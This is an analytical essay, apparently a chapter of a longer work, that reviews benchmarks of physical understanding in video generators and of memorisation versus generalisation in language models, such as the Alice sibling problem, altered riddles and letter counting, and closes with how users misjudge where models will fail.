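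A generator trained on enough varied footage might therefore get most everyday scenes right without having learned a general law. Its errors would then be concentrated in unusual speeds, sizes and combinations. The experiment can't show whether a much larger model trained on real video would eventually learn the law. Kang and colleagues maintained in the peer-reviewed 2025 version that scaling alone is insufficient. But they tested a limited range of model sizes on artificial videos, which supports a conclusion about those models more than one about every larger model. The results do refute the first premise in its weaker sense, because the models predicted familiar motion almost perfectly without having learned the law.

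### Predicting real experiments

Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 physical experiments for Physics-IQ, a benchmark that tests how well generators predict unfamiliar events. In one, a rubber duck interrupts a chain of falling dominoes. In others, a kettlebell or a piece of paper drops onto a pillow. According to *GEOPHYS* (2026), 38 experiments concern solid objects, 15 fluids, eight optics, three heat and two magnetism. Three cameras filmed each experiment twice, producing 396 eight-second videos.

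The generator receives either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a description of the scene, and has to produce the next five seconds. In the domino experiment, the last frame it receives shows the first domino tipping but not yet touching the second.

Software then marks where something moved in the generated video and in the real one. It measures the overlap by dividing the area that moved in both videos by the area that moved in either.

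If the duck keeps half of a chain from falling but the generated video shows all of it falling, the overlap is about one half. A second measure requires the movement to happen at the right time, a third accounts for how much movement there is at each place, and a fourth compares the colours of individual pixels. The score combines all four and is scaled so that 100 is the level at which two real recordings of the same experiment match each other. The scaling is necessary because even real recordings differ, and their areas of movement overlapped by only 0.678 on average.

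Motamed and colleagues tested eight versions of video generators available by early 2025. They also measured realism by showing Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of videos, one real and one generated, and asking it to identify the generated one. An accuracy near 50% means Gemini could hardly tell them apart.

| Generator | Physics-IQ score | Generated video correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet, given several frames | 29.5 | 77.3% |
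| Lumiere, given several frames | 23.0 | 86.9% |
| Runway Gen 3, given one frame | 22.8 | 74.8% |
| Sora, given one frame | 10.0 | 55.6% |

No generator scored close to 100. Some did well on particular scenes; VideoPoet, for example, correctly showed paint smearing on glass. In a clip from Runway Gen 3, someone lowers a burning match into water, and a candle appears from nowhere and catches fire, an impossible sequence even though each frame looks good. In an early trial, Lumiere turned a red pool table green, defaulting to the typical case, as models do when they draw clocks and wine glasses.

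Sora's videos looked the most realistic and had the lowest score, and the researchers concluded that realism and physical understanding are unrelated. The evidence for this is limited. With eight data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. Sora also often cut to another view when the prompt asked for a fixed camera, which the scoring counts as movement in the wrong place. Motamed and colleagues expected its score to rise substantially if a later version kept the camera still. The results do show that a realistic video can be physically wrong, so realism is poor evidence for the second premise.

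### The audit of Physics-IQ

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, June 2026) audited the benchmark, with two of the original researchers as advisers. The audit found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos. One prompt described a paintbrush on a rotating platform when the brush itself was rotating. In 59 reference videos, the software had counted movement unrelated to the experiment, such as a turning piece of equipment, as part of the result.

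Rädsch and colleagues report that 57.6% of the videos needed correction, but their counts imply a slightly lower figure. Of 198 videos, 69 had one problem and 59 had the other, including 20 with both, so 108 videos, or 54.5%, needed correction.

They rewrote the prompts in the format that each developer recommends and removed the irrelevant movement. They also scored each video separately. If two real takes overlap by 0.6 and the generated video overlaps with the real one by 0.3, the generated video scores 0.5 on that measure. The original method averaged across all videos before dividing, which gave some experiments more influence than others.

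Six newer generators changed places as a result. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third, behind Grok Imagine and HunyuanVideo 1.5, and P-Video fell from fourth to last. Four of the 15 pairs of models changed order, and the Kendall correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.46, where 1 means identical and −1 means reversed. The new scoring method alone changed no rankings, so the changes came from the better prompts and cleaner videos.

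Sora 2 gained the most from the new prompts. Its score on the cleaned videos rose from 15.7 to 26.5, partly because the camera moved less, so much of its low score had reflected how it handled instructions rather than how it predicted physical events. Wan 2.2 was the only model that did worse with the new prompts, and its score also fell the most when the irrelevant movement was removed. Even after the corrections, the best model scored only about 35 out of 100.

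The audit also found a large drop in Sora 2's score over time. With the original prompts, it scored 40.6 in a single run from October 2025 but averaged 15.7 in April 2026. A run labelled December 2025 had already scored 16.0. The researchers don't explain the drop, but it shows that a score for "Sora 2" has little meaning without a date.

Some low scores may also be unfair because a generator loses points for a possible outcome that differs from the one on film, such as a ball bouncing slightly to the left instead of the right. Filming each experiment twice allows for some of this variation, but it can't cover every possible outcome.

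### When the prompt gives away the outcome

If a user asks for "an apple falling from a tree" and the generator shows one falling, the video is weak evidence that the generator has learned how gravity works, because it may have just drawn what the text described. *A Mechanistic View* raises this problem. Even a neutral prompt may not solve it, because a language model that expands short prompts, as Sora's did, might turn "a hand lets go of an apple" into a description of the fall.

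Rädsch and colleagues compare a good prompt to an exam question. It should describe the setup and what starts the event clearly enough for a person to predict the result, without giving the result away. This is hard to do. For one experiment, the original prompt described a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck, and the ball in HunyuanVideo's video stopped before reaching the duck. The revised prompt states that the ball "hits the rubber duck", so the generator still has to predict how the duck moves, but not whether the ball reaches it. Some of the improvement from the new prompts may come from added information like this.

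A direct test would use the same first frame with three prompts: the hand opens, the hand opens and the apple falls, and the hand opens and the apple rises. If the apple falls with the first prompt, the generator has supplied the outcome itself, but if it falls only with the second, the outcome came from the text. The third prompt would show how readily the text overrides gravity, though following that prompt isn't necessarily a failure, because users often want impossible scenes.

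The problem doesn't affect Kang and colleagues' main experiments, in which the models received only video frames. In an additional test, the researchers added a written description of the starting conditions. The description made no difference in familiar cases and raised the error considerably in unfamiliar ones, so it didn't make up for the lack of a learned rule, at least in small models of this kind.

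### Measurements of newer generators

Physics-IQ measures where things move, which is only an indirect sign that they obey a law. *PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, October 2026) used specialised vision models to estimate quantities such as position, size and speed from generated videos, then checked them against physical laws. Each of its 600 scenes has two versions, one with only a text prompt and one that adds a starting image. The table gives some of the text-only scores, out of 100.

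| Model | Following the prompt | Picture and motion quality | Geometry | Movement and persistence | Mechanics and conservation laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 92.2 | 68.4 | 52.2 | 55.6 | 30.0 |
| MiniMax H3 | 88.0 | 55.4 | 52.6 | 51.5 | 25.3 |
| Wan 2.1 | 64.8 | 63.4 | 50.6 | 55.3 | 24.8 |
| LingBot-Video | 72.8 | 58.0 | 42.8 | 51.1 | 22.5 |
| Wan 2.2 | 73.1 | 68.1 | 49.2 | 52.9 | 20.5 |
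| SANA-Video 2.0 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 47.0 | 52.2 | 18.7 |

The last column, mechanics, covers whether objects stay balanced, respond properly to forces and conserve momentum and energy. All six models had their lowest or second-lowest score there. A starting image didn't help much, as scores with one ranged from 19.5 to 29.0. Wan 2.2 almost equalled Seedance 2.5 on picture quality but came fifth on mechanics. This supports the distinction between appearance and physics better than Sora's result does.

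The columns are not strictly comparable, because Chen and colleagues chose the thresholds for each measurement by hand. A score of 30 doesn't mean 30% of the videos obeyed the laws. The vision models can also measure a speed or a distance incorrectly, which may lower a generator's score.

*Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark from July, tries to locate the point at which a generator fails. Its 400 cases involve simple objects that fall, slide, collide or stay still. The first frame shows numbers such as mass and starting speed next to each object. In the perception tasks, the generator has to reproduce those numbers or pick out the relevant objects. In the formulation tasks, it has to select the right law or show where the objects will be at a given time. In the deduction task, it has to generate the whole motion. An object dropped from rest, for example, should fall

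h = ½gt²,

or about 19.6 metres after two seconds.

Seedance 2.0 scored highest of the five video generators, averaging 0.473 out of 1. The table compares Wan 2.2 with VBVR-Wan2.2, a version trained further on artificial reasoning tasks.

| Task | Wan 2.2 | VBVR-Wan2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the numbers | 0.645 | 0.923 |
| Pick out the objects | 0.257 | 0.502 |
| Select the law | 0.009 | 0.001 |
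| Show positions at a given time | 0.275 | 0.239 |
| Generate the motion | 0.149 | 0.201 |
| Average | 0.267 | 0.373 |

The additional training raised the average score by 0.106, but nearly all of the gain came from the two perception tasks. Motion generation improved only slightly, so the higher average is not evidence of better physics.

The scores for selecting the law are also hard to interpret, because the generator has to answer by making a video that ends with the letter, the formula and the numbers written on a white background. The question has four options, so guessing should produce the right letter about a quarter of the time. Scores near zero suggest that the models couldn't write out such an answer, regardless of what they had learned about the law. Misspelt signs are a related problem.

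*Apple-π* also reports that models do worse on real footage than on simulations and that they have trouble when several laws apply. Wan 2.2 scored 0.224 on real footage and 0.310 on simulations, while HunyuanVideo 1.5 scored 0.146 and 0.208. The results for several laws are less consistent. Wan 2.2 had its lowest score when several laws applied, but HunyuanVideo 1.5 and VBVR-Wan2.2 did even worse on gravity alone.

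### Playing videos backwards

A generator might have learned more about physics than its finished videos show. *YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested for this without generating any videos. The researchers paired each of 1,232 real videos with a reversed copy and added the same noise to both. When a diffusion model removes noise, it makes larger errors on videos that are improbable given what it has learned. If it has learned that shattered vases don't reassemble, its error on a video of a hammer shattering a vase should be larger when the video is reversed.

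The first measure is the share of reversed videos that a model recognises as reversed, with 50% expected from guessing. However, a model might recognise a reversed video just because people usually walk forwards. The second measure therefore takes the share for videos with a clear cause and effect and subtracts the share for videos without one, such as a car on a motorway. If a model recognises 70% of the reversed causal videos and 62% of the others, its causal score is 8 percentage points.

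Several of the 13 open models recognised the direction of time more often than chance, and some less than half the time. People did better than the models on every group of videos except human actions. LTX-Video and HunyuanVideo were among the best at recognising direction but had poor causal scores. Models from the Wan and CogVideo families had the highest causal scores, but the method doesn't fully establish what they had learned. For example, breaking glass may look stranger in reverse than a passing car simply because its motion is less symmetrical.

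Models with more parameters tended to place higher in the combined ranking (a Kendall correlation of 0.66), which had almost no relation to how attractive the models' videos were (0.10). Xie and colleagues conclude that scaling improves a model's grasp of cause and effect. Kang and colleagues, by contrast, found no benefit from scale on cases outside the training range. The two results are compatible, because everyday videos are mostly close to the training data, where scale helped Kang and colleagues' models too. The larger models also tended to be newer, so size may not fully explain their higher ranking.

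### Solving visual problems with video

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer, Li and colleagues make the most optimistic recent case, arguing that video generators can solve visual problems they weren't trained to solve. They report gains from Google's Veo 2 to its successor, Veo 3, and compare the sequence of frames to the written steps of a language model's reasoning. Three of them had also worked on Physics-IQ, so the two lines of research don't come from rival groups.

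A video generator that solves a maze by showing a path through it must be doing more than copying a familiar video. This is evidence that it can generalise, but not necessarily that it has learned physics, since a maze can be solved without any knowledge of forces or masses. Improvement from one version to the next also doesn't show whether the newer version learned a rule or trained on more varied examples.

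He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VGI-Bench*, checked the claim on 27 kinds of tasks, including mazes, knots and stacking objects. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, gave each video one score for reaching the goal and another for obeying the rules, and the benchmark multiplies the two. A frozen video obeys the rules but achieves nothing, so it scores close to zero. If a video breaks one rule x times, its score for that rule is

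1 / (x + 1),

or one third after two violations.

Seedance 2.0 scored highest overall of nine generators, with 51.0 out of 100, and Veo 3.1 scored 32.0. On tasks that involve handling objects, Seedance scored 56.0. These scores don't estimate general ability, because the researchers kept a task only if at least one generator solved a sample and at least one failed, which makes very high and very low scores unlikely.

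He and colleagues also found that the generator settled on an approximate solution in its early passes at removing noise, and that later passes mostly refined this solution, even when it was wrong. A person writing out a calculation can notice a mistake and go back, but these generators rarely did, which limits the comparison between frames and reasoning steps. Practice on artificial tasks also improved performance on realistic ones, but only as far as it covered the necessary skills.

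### Marcus's objection and the replies

Marcus based his objection on errors in Sora's early videos, where chairs levitated, glasses leapt into the air and people or animals appeared and vanished. He argued that the laws of physics concern objects, whereas Sora deals only with pixels, so whenever the two conflict, the generator will keep the image smooth even if it gets the object wrong. Kang and colleagues' results fit this well, since their models kept a ball's colour, which fills many pixels, but not its shape.

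One reply is that such errors are evidence against a complete world model but not a partial one. A generator may have learned how dominoes fall but not how glass breaks, and Motamed and colleagues found that most of the models they tested succeeded in some experiments. *World Models*, a June 2026 survey, similarly concludes that current generators have learned regularities that correlate with physical behaviour, such as that objects usually fall, but that nothing forces them to obey physical laws.

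Another reply to Marcus is that a model trained on pixels could still learn about objects, just as language models trained on text learned grammar. This objection is fair, but it shows only that such learning is possible. Tests with new cases are still needed to find out whether a generator has done it.

In *Sora's Surreal Physics*, an earlier post, Marcus also predicted that many of the errors would be hard to remedy. He reasoned that most of them don't occur in the training data, so they must come from how the system reconstructs reality. Kang and colleagues' experiments weaken that inference. No ball in their training videos spontaneously reversed direction or turned into a square, but the models produced both errors by imitating the wrong example. So an error that never appears in the training data can still come from gaps in that data. Filling such gaps can greatly reduce errors. Training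 on more combinations of objects reduced the share of wrong videos from 67% to 10%.

More footage may not be enough when the video doesn't contain the necessary information. In some of Kang and colleagues' videos, a ball and a gap differed in size by about one pixel, and the models couldn't reliably determine whether the ball would fit through. A film of a closed box doesn't show how heavy the box is until someone tries to lift it. Motamed and colleagues are optimistic that predicting video could still lead to much better physical understanding, but they leave open whether a model will eventually have to act on the world and observe the results.

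## Corrected answers and tests with varied questions

When a new model counts three r's in "strawberry", its developers may have improved its spelling or only that one answer. The more famous the question, the harder it is to tell, because people discuss viral failures in articles and forum threads that give the right answer, and AI companies collect those pages as training data.

### Four ways to pass a famous question

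When a later model answers a famous question correctly, it may have memorised the answer or looked it up on the web. Its developers may have trained it on many questions of the same kind, or its general ability may have improved. These explanations predict different results when a tester changes the question.

| How the model passes | New names and numbers | Usual wrong answer is now right | Search switched off | Related question of another kind |
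|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answer | No better than before | Often gives the famous answer | Original still right | No better than before |
| Look-up | Right only if the model adapts what it finds | Often repeats the answer it finds | Original wrong again | No better than before |
| Training on that kind of question | Right | Right if the training included such cases | Original still right | Little or no better |
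| Better general ability | Right | Right | Original still right | Better |

When testers vary a question, the change has to alter the correct answer. If they only move the car wash from 50 metres away to 80, a model that has memorised "drive" will still pass.

*The Car Wash Test*, a blog post written with an AI model's help, concludes that Gemini 3 Fast passed because it had looked up the test on the web. The author didn't repeat the question with search switched off, and Gemini 3 Flash had answered correctly all ten times in Opper's test, so it may not have needed to look anything up.

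A model trained on one kind of question can do well on new examples without learning a general method. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, models trained to find shortest paths did well on maps they had never seen but consistently failed when the problems got longer. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, scored well on benchmarks but struggled when the problems' difficulty or assumptions changed.

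### A family problem in several versions

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, tested whether models had a general method for solving a short problem. Alice has some brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. The typical wrong answer is M. The researchers varied the numbers but kept the problem's structure and difficulty the same.

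| Version | Brothers | Sisters | Mentioned first | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | Brothers | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | Sisters | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | Sisters | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | Brothers | 2 |

Each model received every version at least 30 times. In the main comparison of models without a reasoning mode, GPT-4o averaged 58.9%, Claude 3 Opus 50.7% and GPT-4 48.0%. No other model in that comparison reached 40%, and many never gave a right answer. Accuracy also varied widely between versions. GPT-4 was almost always wrong on version 3 and almost always right on version 4, whether the prompt asked it to think carefully or to give only the answer.

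*Alice in Wonderland* (2024), an earlier and longer version of the paper, shows that the wrong answers to version 3 clustered on four, the number of Alice's sisters, so sampling several answers and taking the most common one, which helped with letter counts, would not help here.

To check that the models could handle the parts of the problem, the researchers kept the setting and changed the question. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. Models that almost always failed the original problem mostly got these right in every version. The question about girls is the most informative control because, in version 3, it has the same first sentence as the original and the same answer, five. The models could therefore read the sentence and add one to four, but often failed to count Alice among her brother's sisters.

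### Why a large swing is evidence against a general method

Adding one to four is hardly more difficult than adding one to one. A model that always used the rule "sisters plus one" should thus do about equally well on all four versions. If a model uses the rule on a share q of its tries, and is right by some other route on a share g of the rest, then

accuracy = q + (1 − q)g.

GPT-4's accuracy on version 3 was close to zero, so q must also have been close to zero there. On version 4, either q was much higher or a shortcut happened to give the right answer. Under either explanation, GPT-4's success depended on details that don't matter to the rule.

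This doesn't show that the model lacked the rule. The researchers read the better models' correct answers and found that the reasoning was also correct. The models reached the rule only some of the time, much as some models could state the requirement in the car wash question and still recommend walking.

A swing can also come from chance or wording. Chance can't explain GPT-4's results, because with 60 tries per version the standard error is at most about 6.5 percentage points. The wording differs in whether brothers or sisters come first, but order alone doesn't account for GPT-4o's pattern in Nezhurina and colleagues' data. When they added the redundant sentence "Alice is female", GPT-4o did well on versions 2 and 4 and badly on 1 and 3, and each pair contains both orders.

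However, in versions 2 and 4, Alice also has more brothers than sisters, and the correct answers are the two smallest of the four. Four versions are too few to separate the effects of these features. A better test would combine each order with large and small numbers of brothers and sisters. The researchers name the limited variety of their problems as a key weakness.

The format of a multiple-choice test can also change a model's score. In *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues found that the score of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model, on the exam benchmark MMLU ranged from 36 to 89 as the length of the answer options changed. A swing like this may reflect a bias towards long options more than a gap in knowledge. It is still a failure to generalise, but it needs a different fix than a gap in knowledge would.

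### Reasoning models and standard benchmarks

To test models that reason at length before answering, Nezhurina and colleagues switched to less familiar problems because their original one was public. One replaces siblings with male and female friends, another asks about cousins, and a third describes overlapping circles of colleagues. Most reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters averaged 30% to 60% accuracy, while the largest models without a reasoning mode stayed well below 20%. Accuracy still varied widely between versions, including for DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% and varied much less, though the researchers couldn't rule out that these models had trained on similar problems.

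The table compares percentage scores on the friends problem with those on three standard benchmarks. AIME is a high-school mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a set of competition-style problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. "R1-distilled" models are smaller models trained on reasoning written by a DeepSeek model.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Friends problem |
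|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7 | 89.0 | 60.1 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 58.8 |
| R1-distilled Llama-70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 53.7 |
| o1-mini | 63.6 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 52.9 |
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 41.7 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 15.0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 10.7 |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 69.0 | 90.0 | 53.7 | 7.0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 0.3 |

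The last model beats s1.1-32B on all three benchmarks but almost never solves the friends problem. A score that close to zero suggests a consistent misreading of the question or trouble with the answer format more than erratic reasoning.

The researchers conclude that standard benchmarks fail to detect poor generalisation. This is true of individual models, but the benchmarks still provide some information. Across these eight models, scores on the friends problem correlate with GPQA scores at about 0.6 and with AIME scores at about 0.3, though eight models are too few to establish either figure. The newest of the study's main models, o3-mini, dates from January 2025, so the study's results don't describe the models of late 2026.

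### Models that pass the original and fail a variant

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the clearest case of a model that answers a known problem correctly but can't reliably solve similar ones. Anthropic released it in June 2024, about a month after the Alice problem became public, and it solved nearly every version, as well as one about Bob instead of Alice. The researchers then gave it a similar problem that they had not yet published: Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, and Bob has six brothers. How many brothers does Alice have? The answer is seven, because Bob counts too. The model's accuracy dropped sharply on this problem and varied from version to version.

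The researchers suspect that Anthropic had trained Claude on the original problem or something close to it. To test whether such training could produce this pattern, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples generated from the original. Llama went from almost no correct answers to nearly all correct on most versions. It also did well on the Bob version but still did badly on the new problem. This shows that the explanation is possible but doesn't establish that it is what happened to Claude. A month leaves little time for new web pages to enter a model's main training data, so any exposure probably came in later tuning.

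Changing only the names and numbers would not have revealed this failure, because Claude had no trouble with those changes. The researchers found it only by slightly changing the problem's structure.

Removing the difficulty from a well-known problem can also reveal a memorised answer. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the day he leaves to Monday, which makes the obvious reading correct. They made 30 pairs of original and changed riddles and asked nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each question ten times. They also tested 100 people, who answered in writing without a time limit.

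| | Original riddles | Trick removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse when the riddles were altered to remove the trick, and 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles came from answering as if there were a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance dropped least. The researchers report that no model used a reasoning mode, though they explicitly switched it off only for Qwen3.5.

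The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This links the errors to memory more directly than the drop in accuracy does, since some altered riddles might have been confusing for other reasons.

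Researchers can also rewrite the simplified problem so that it no longer resembles the famous one. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* does this with a puzzle about 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. With these numbers, they can never all become the same colour. The simplified version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. The rewritten version replaces the chameleons with football fans. The table gives percentage scores on 64 such sets of problems.

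| Model | Famous puzzle | Simplified | Simplified and rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models in this comparison did better when the simplified puzzle no longer looked like the original, so the resemblance caused part of the problem. OpenAI's o3 did about equally well on all three kinds, as we would expect if it used a general method. But on the full set of 97 puzzles, which also includes questions about strategy, its score fell from 87.6% to 74.2%.

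A correct answer to a variant may also rest on bad reasoning. The model o1 correctly answered that all the chameleons could end up the same colour, but it adapted the original puzzle's proof and never showed how this could happen. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) is named for this tendency to reproduce stock solutions. Leading models scored almost perfectly on its 25 classic puzzles but much worse on 149 variants. Prompts that asked for structured thinking helped but did not close the gap.

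Some models passed both. In *Alice in Wonderland*, o1-preview solved the original family problem, the unpublished one and the harder problem about cousins nearly every time. On the problem about colleagues, it scored below 60% on one version and above 80% on another. With only 30 tries per version, the study's minimum, a gap of 20 points could be due to chance.

### A test for "strawberry"

To find out what lies behind a model's correct answer to the strawberry question, a tester could use four sets of questions:

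- The original question, asked 100 times.
- Counts of other letters in 100 other words, such as the e's in "nevertheless" (four). The tester leaves out any question whose answer is three, so that repeating the famous answer never earns a point.
- Counts of the r's in 100 words that have two, such as "blueberry" and "carriage". Here the usual wrong answer to the original question is right.
- The position of the first r in 100 words, which requires the same knowledge of spelling but no counting.

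The misspelling "strawbery" would make a neater minimal pair, but a model that took it for a typing error could reasonably answer three.

The tester asks each question in the last three sets three times, each time in a new conversation, with web search and code execution switched off. Repeating the original question with search on would show whether the model had been looking up the answer. A hundred people answer questions from each set in the same wording. The tester also runs the model's predecessor, because a score of 70% on new words is hard to interpret without the earlier model's score.

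All the scores in this table are invented. They show the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | People | Old model | Memorised answer | Trained on letter counts | General improvement with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r's in "strawberry" | 97 | 10 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Other letters and words | 95 | 70 | 71 | 96 | 95 |
| Words with two r's | 96 | 78 | 55 | 97 | 96 |
| Position of the first r | 94 | 45 | 44 | 47 | 93 |

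The model with the memorised answer gains 90 points on the original question but only one point on other words. Its accuracy on words with two r's falls from 78% to 55%. If most of its new errors on those words are "three", it is applying the memorised answer to the wrong questions.

The generally improved model scores within two points of people on every set, a difference too small to be meaningful with 100 words. The model trained on letter counts scores just as well on the first three sets, and only the last one shows how narrow its improvement is. Real results will often be mixed. When researchers trained GPT-4o to count r's, for example, it also improved on m's but not on a's.

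The tester should choose new words each time and keep them private until the test is over, because published variants can enter training data as the original did.

### Whether many repairs add up to general competence

Developers could reply that the difference between targeted and general repairs matters less as repairs accumulate. A person's competence also consists of many separately learned skills, and Fascendini and colleagues note that children often overuse a new strategy before they learn when it applies. If each repair also improves some related tasks, enough repairs might leave few gaps. In the simulated videos of falling shapes, training on more combinations greatly reduced errors on new combinations.

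Some evidence from the family problems supports the reply. s1.1-32B had the highest score in the table on the friends problem, even though it was trained on a small collection of worked reasoning unrelated to these problems. Its accuracy still varied widely between versions, so the training improved its performance but did not make it reliable.

The main objection is that new questions often require combining skills, and learning each skill separately may not be enough. *OMEGA* (Dziri, 2025), a benchmark of mathematical problems, distinguishes extending a learned skill to unfamiliar problems, combining ideas in new ways and discovering new strategies. After fine-tuning, Qwen models improved notably at extending skills, to a limited degree at combining them, and little or not at all on problems that needed a new strategy. Fixing one skill can also weaken another. For example, training Llama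 3 to count one letter made it worse at counting distinct letters.

To test the reply, researchers could train copies of one model on 10, 20, 40 and 80 kinds of simple question, then test every copy on the same 20 untrained kinds. If many narrow repairs produce a general improvement, accuracy on those 20 should rise with the number of kinds in training, and it should vary less between equivalent versions of a question. Accuracy should also improve on questions that combine two repaired skills. If accuracy rises only on the kinds used in training, each new viral failure will need its own repair.

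## Why these failures are hard to predict

Developers can repair a failure only after someone has found it. Users might foresee it from their experience with a model, developers might catch it in tests before release, or theorists might predict it from a theory of how models work. Viral failures make models seem less predictable than they are, because a mistake that everyone expected rarely becomes famous. But users, developers and theorists also miss failures for more general reasons.

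### What users infer from one answer

Nobody can try a model on every question, so people look at a few answers and guess how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses with an online survey in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey didn't name any models. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in MMLU and in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection chosen to be difficult for language models.

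For most random pairs of questions, seeing one answer didn't change people's expectations about the other. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs where it did. Given one pair that changed people's expectations and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time, so people's inferences follow regular patterns. BERT also estimated that a wrong answer would change expectations more often than a right one (46% against 32%).

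Vafa and colleagues then compared BERT's estimates of people's expectations with the actual answers of eight models. In their score, b is the probability people give to a correct answer, y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α is the weight on wrong answers:

score = average of [yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)] / average of [y + α(1 − y)]

A higher score means people's expectations match the model better. The weight α reflects how harmful mistakes are. At α = 1, a person should use the model whenever it has at least a 50% chance of being right, and at α = 99, only when the chance is at least 99%. The table gives the scores for five of the models.

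| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at the 99% threshold. The researchers conclude that larger models can make people overconfident.

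The evidence for this is weak. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions the model got wrong, and is close to the average of 1 − b on them. The table implies that, on the questions each model got wrong, people would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right and Alpaca about 61%. With only 500 sampled pairs of questions, a difference this small could be due to chance, although the Llama 2 models' scores also fell as the models got larger.

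The score also doesn't reward a model for making fewer mistakes, so GPT-4 could score lower than Alpaca and still give users far fewer wrong answers that they trust. The result is better read as evidence that people were no better at spotting GPT-4's weak points than those of a much weaker model. The published scores stop at GPT-4, and the researchers note that people's expectations may change as they learn more about these systems.

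### How a better model can serve a user worse

Vafa and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how a more capable model can do worse in use. One model can only do arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user has 100 questions of each kind and tries out both models before deciding what to ask them.

| | Narrow model | Broad model |
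|---|---|---|
| Can answer | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, multivariable calculus |
| User concludes that it can do | Arithmetic | All three subjects |
| Questions asked | 100 | 300 |
| Right answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |

The broad model can answer everything the narrow one can, and more. But if a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, the narrow model is worth 100 to this user and the broad one is worth 200 − 100c. The broad model is therefore worse whenever c is greater than 1, as it would be for medical advice. It would still rank first on a benchmark with a fixed set of questions.

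The user's inference would have been sound about a person, since hardly anyone can do multivariable calculus without the single-variable kind. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people judge what is difficult for language models by what is difficult for humans, even though the two differ, according to a summary of their work in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025). In the experiment described in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI system's abilities to be closely correlated, and still did after seeing evidence against it.

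How hard a question is for a model depends on what the model trained on and the form in which it receives the question. In one of Vafa and colleagues' examples, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered an economics question correctly but got a sum with small whole numbers wrong. In another, it correctly worked out which position one football player ended up in, then failed on an almost identical question about a different player. In both cases, people who had seen the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

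The same habit can make people too pessimistic. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites a finding by Papenmeier and colleagues that people considered a predictive model less accurate when its errors were on tasks described as easy. Someone who sees a chatbot miscount the r's in "strawberry" may therefore stop using it for work it does well. People can also misjudge what is easy for people. For example, more than a quarter of human participants got the car wash question wrong by choosing to walk.

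### Rare questions in testing and in use

Developers can test far more questions than any one user, but their tests are still small compared with a popular model's use. Suppose that one kind of question makes up 1 in 100,000 user queries, and that a developer tests a model on 10,000 queries drawn at random from the same source. The probability that the test includes at least one question of this kind is

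1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 10%. After release, 10 million user queries will contain about 100 such questions. To have a 95% chance of including even one in the test, the developer would need about 300,000 random queries.

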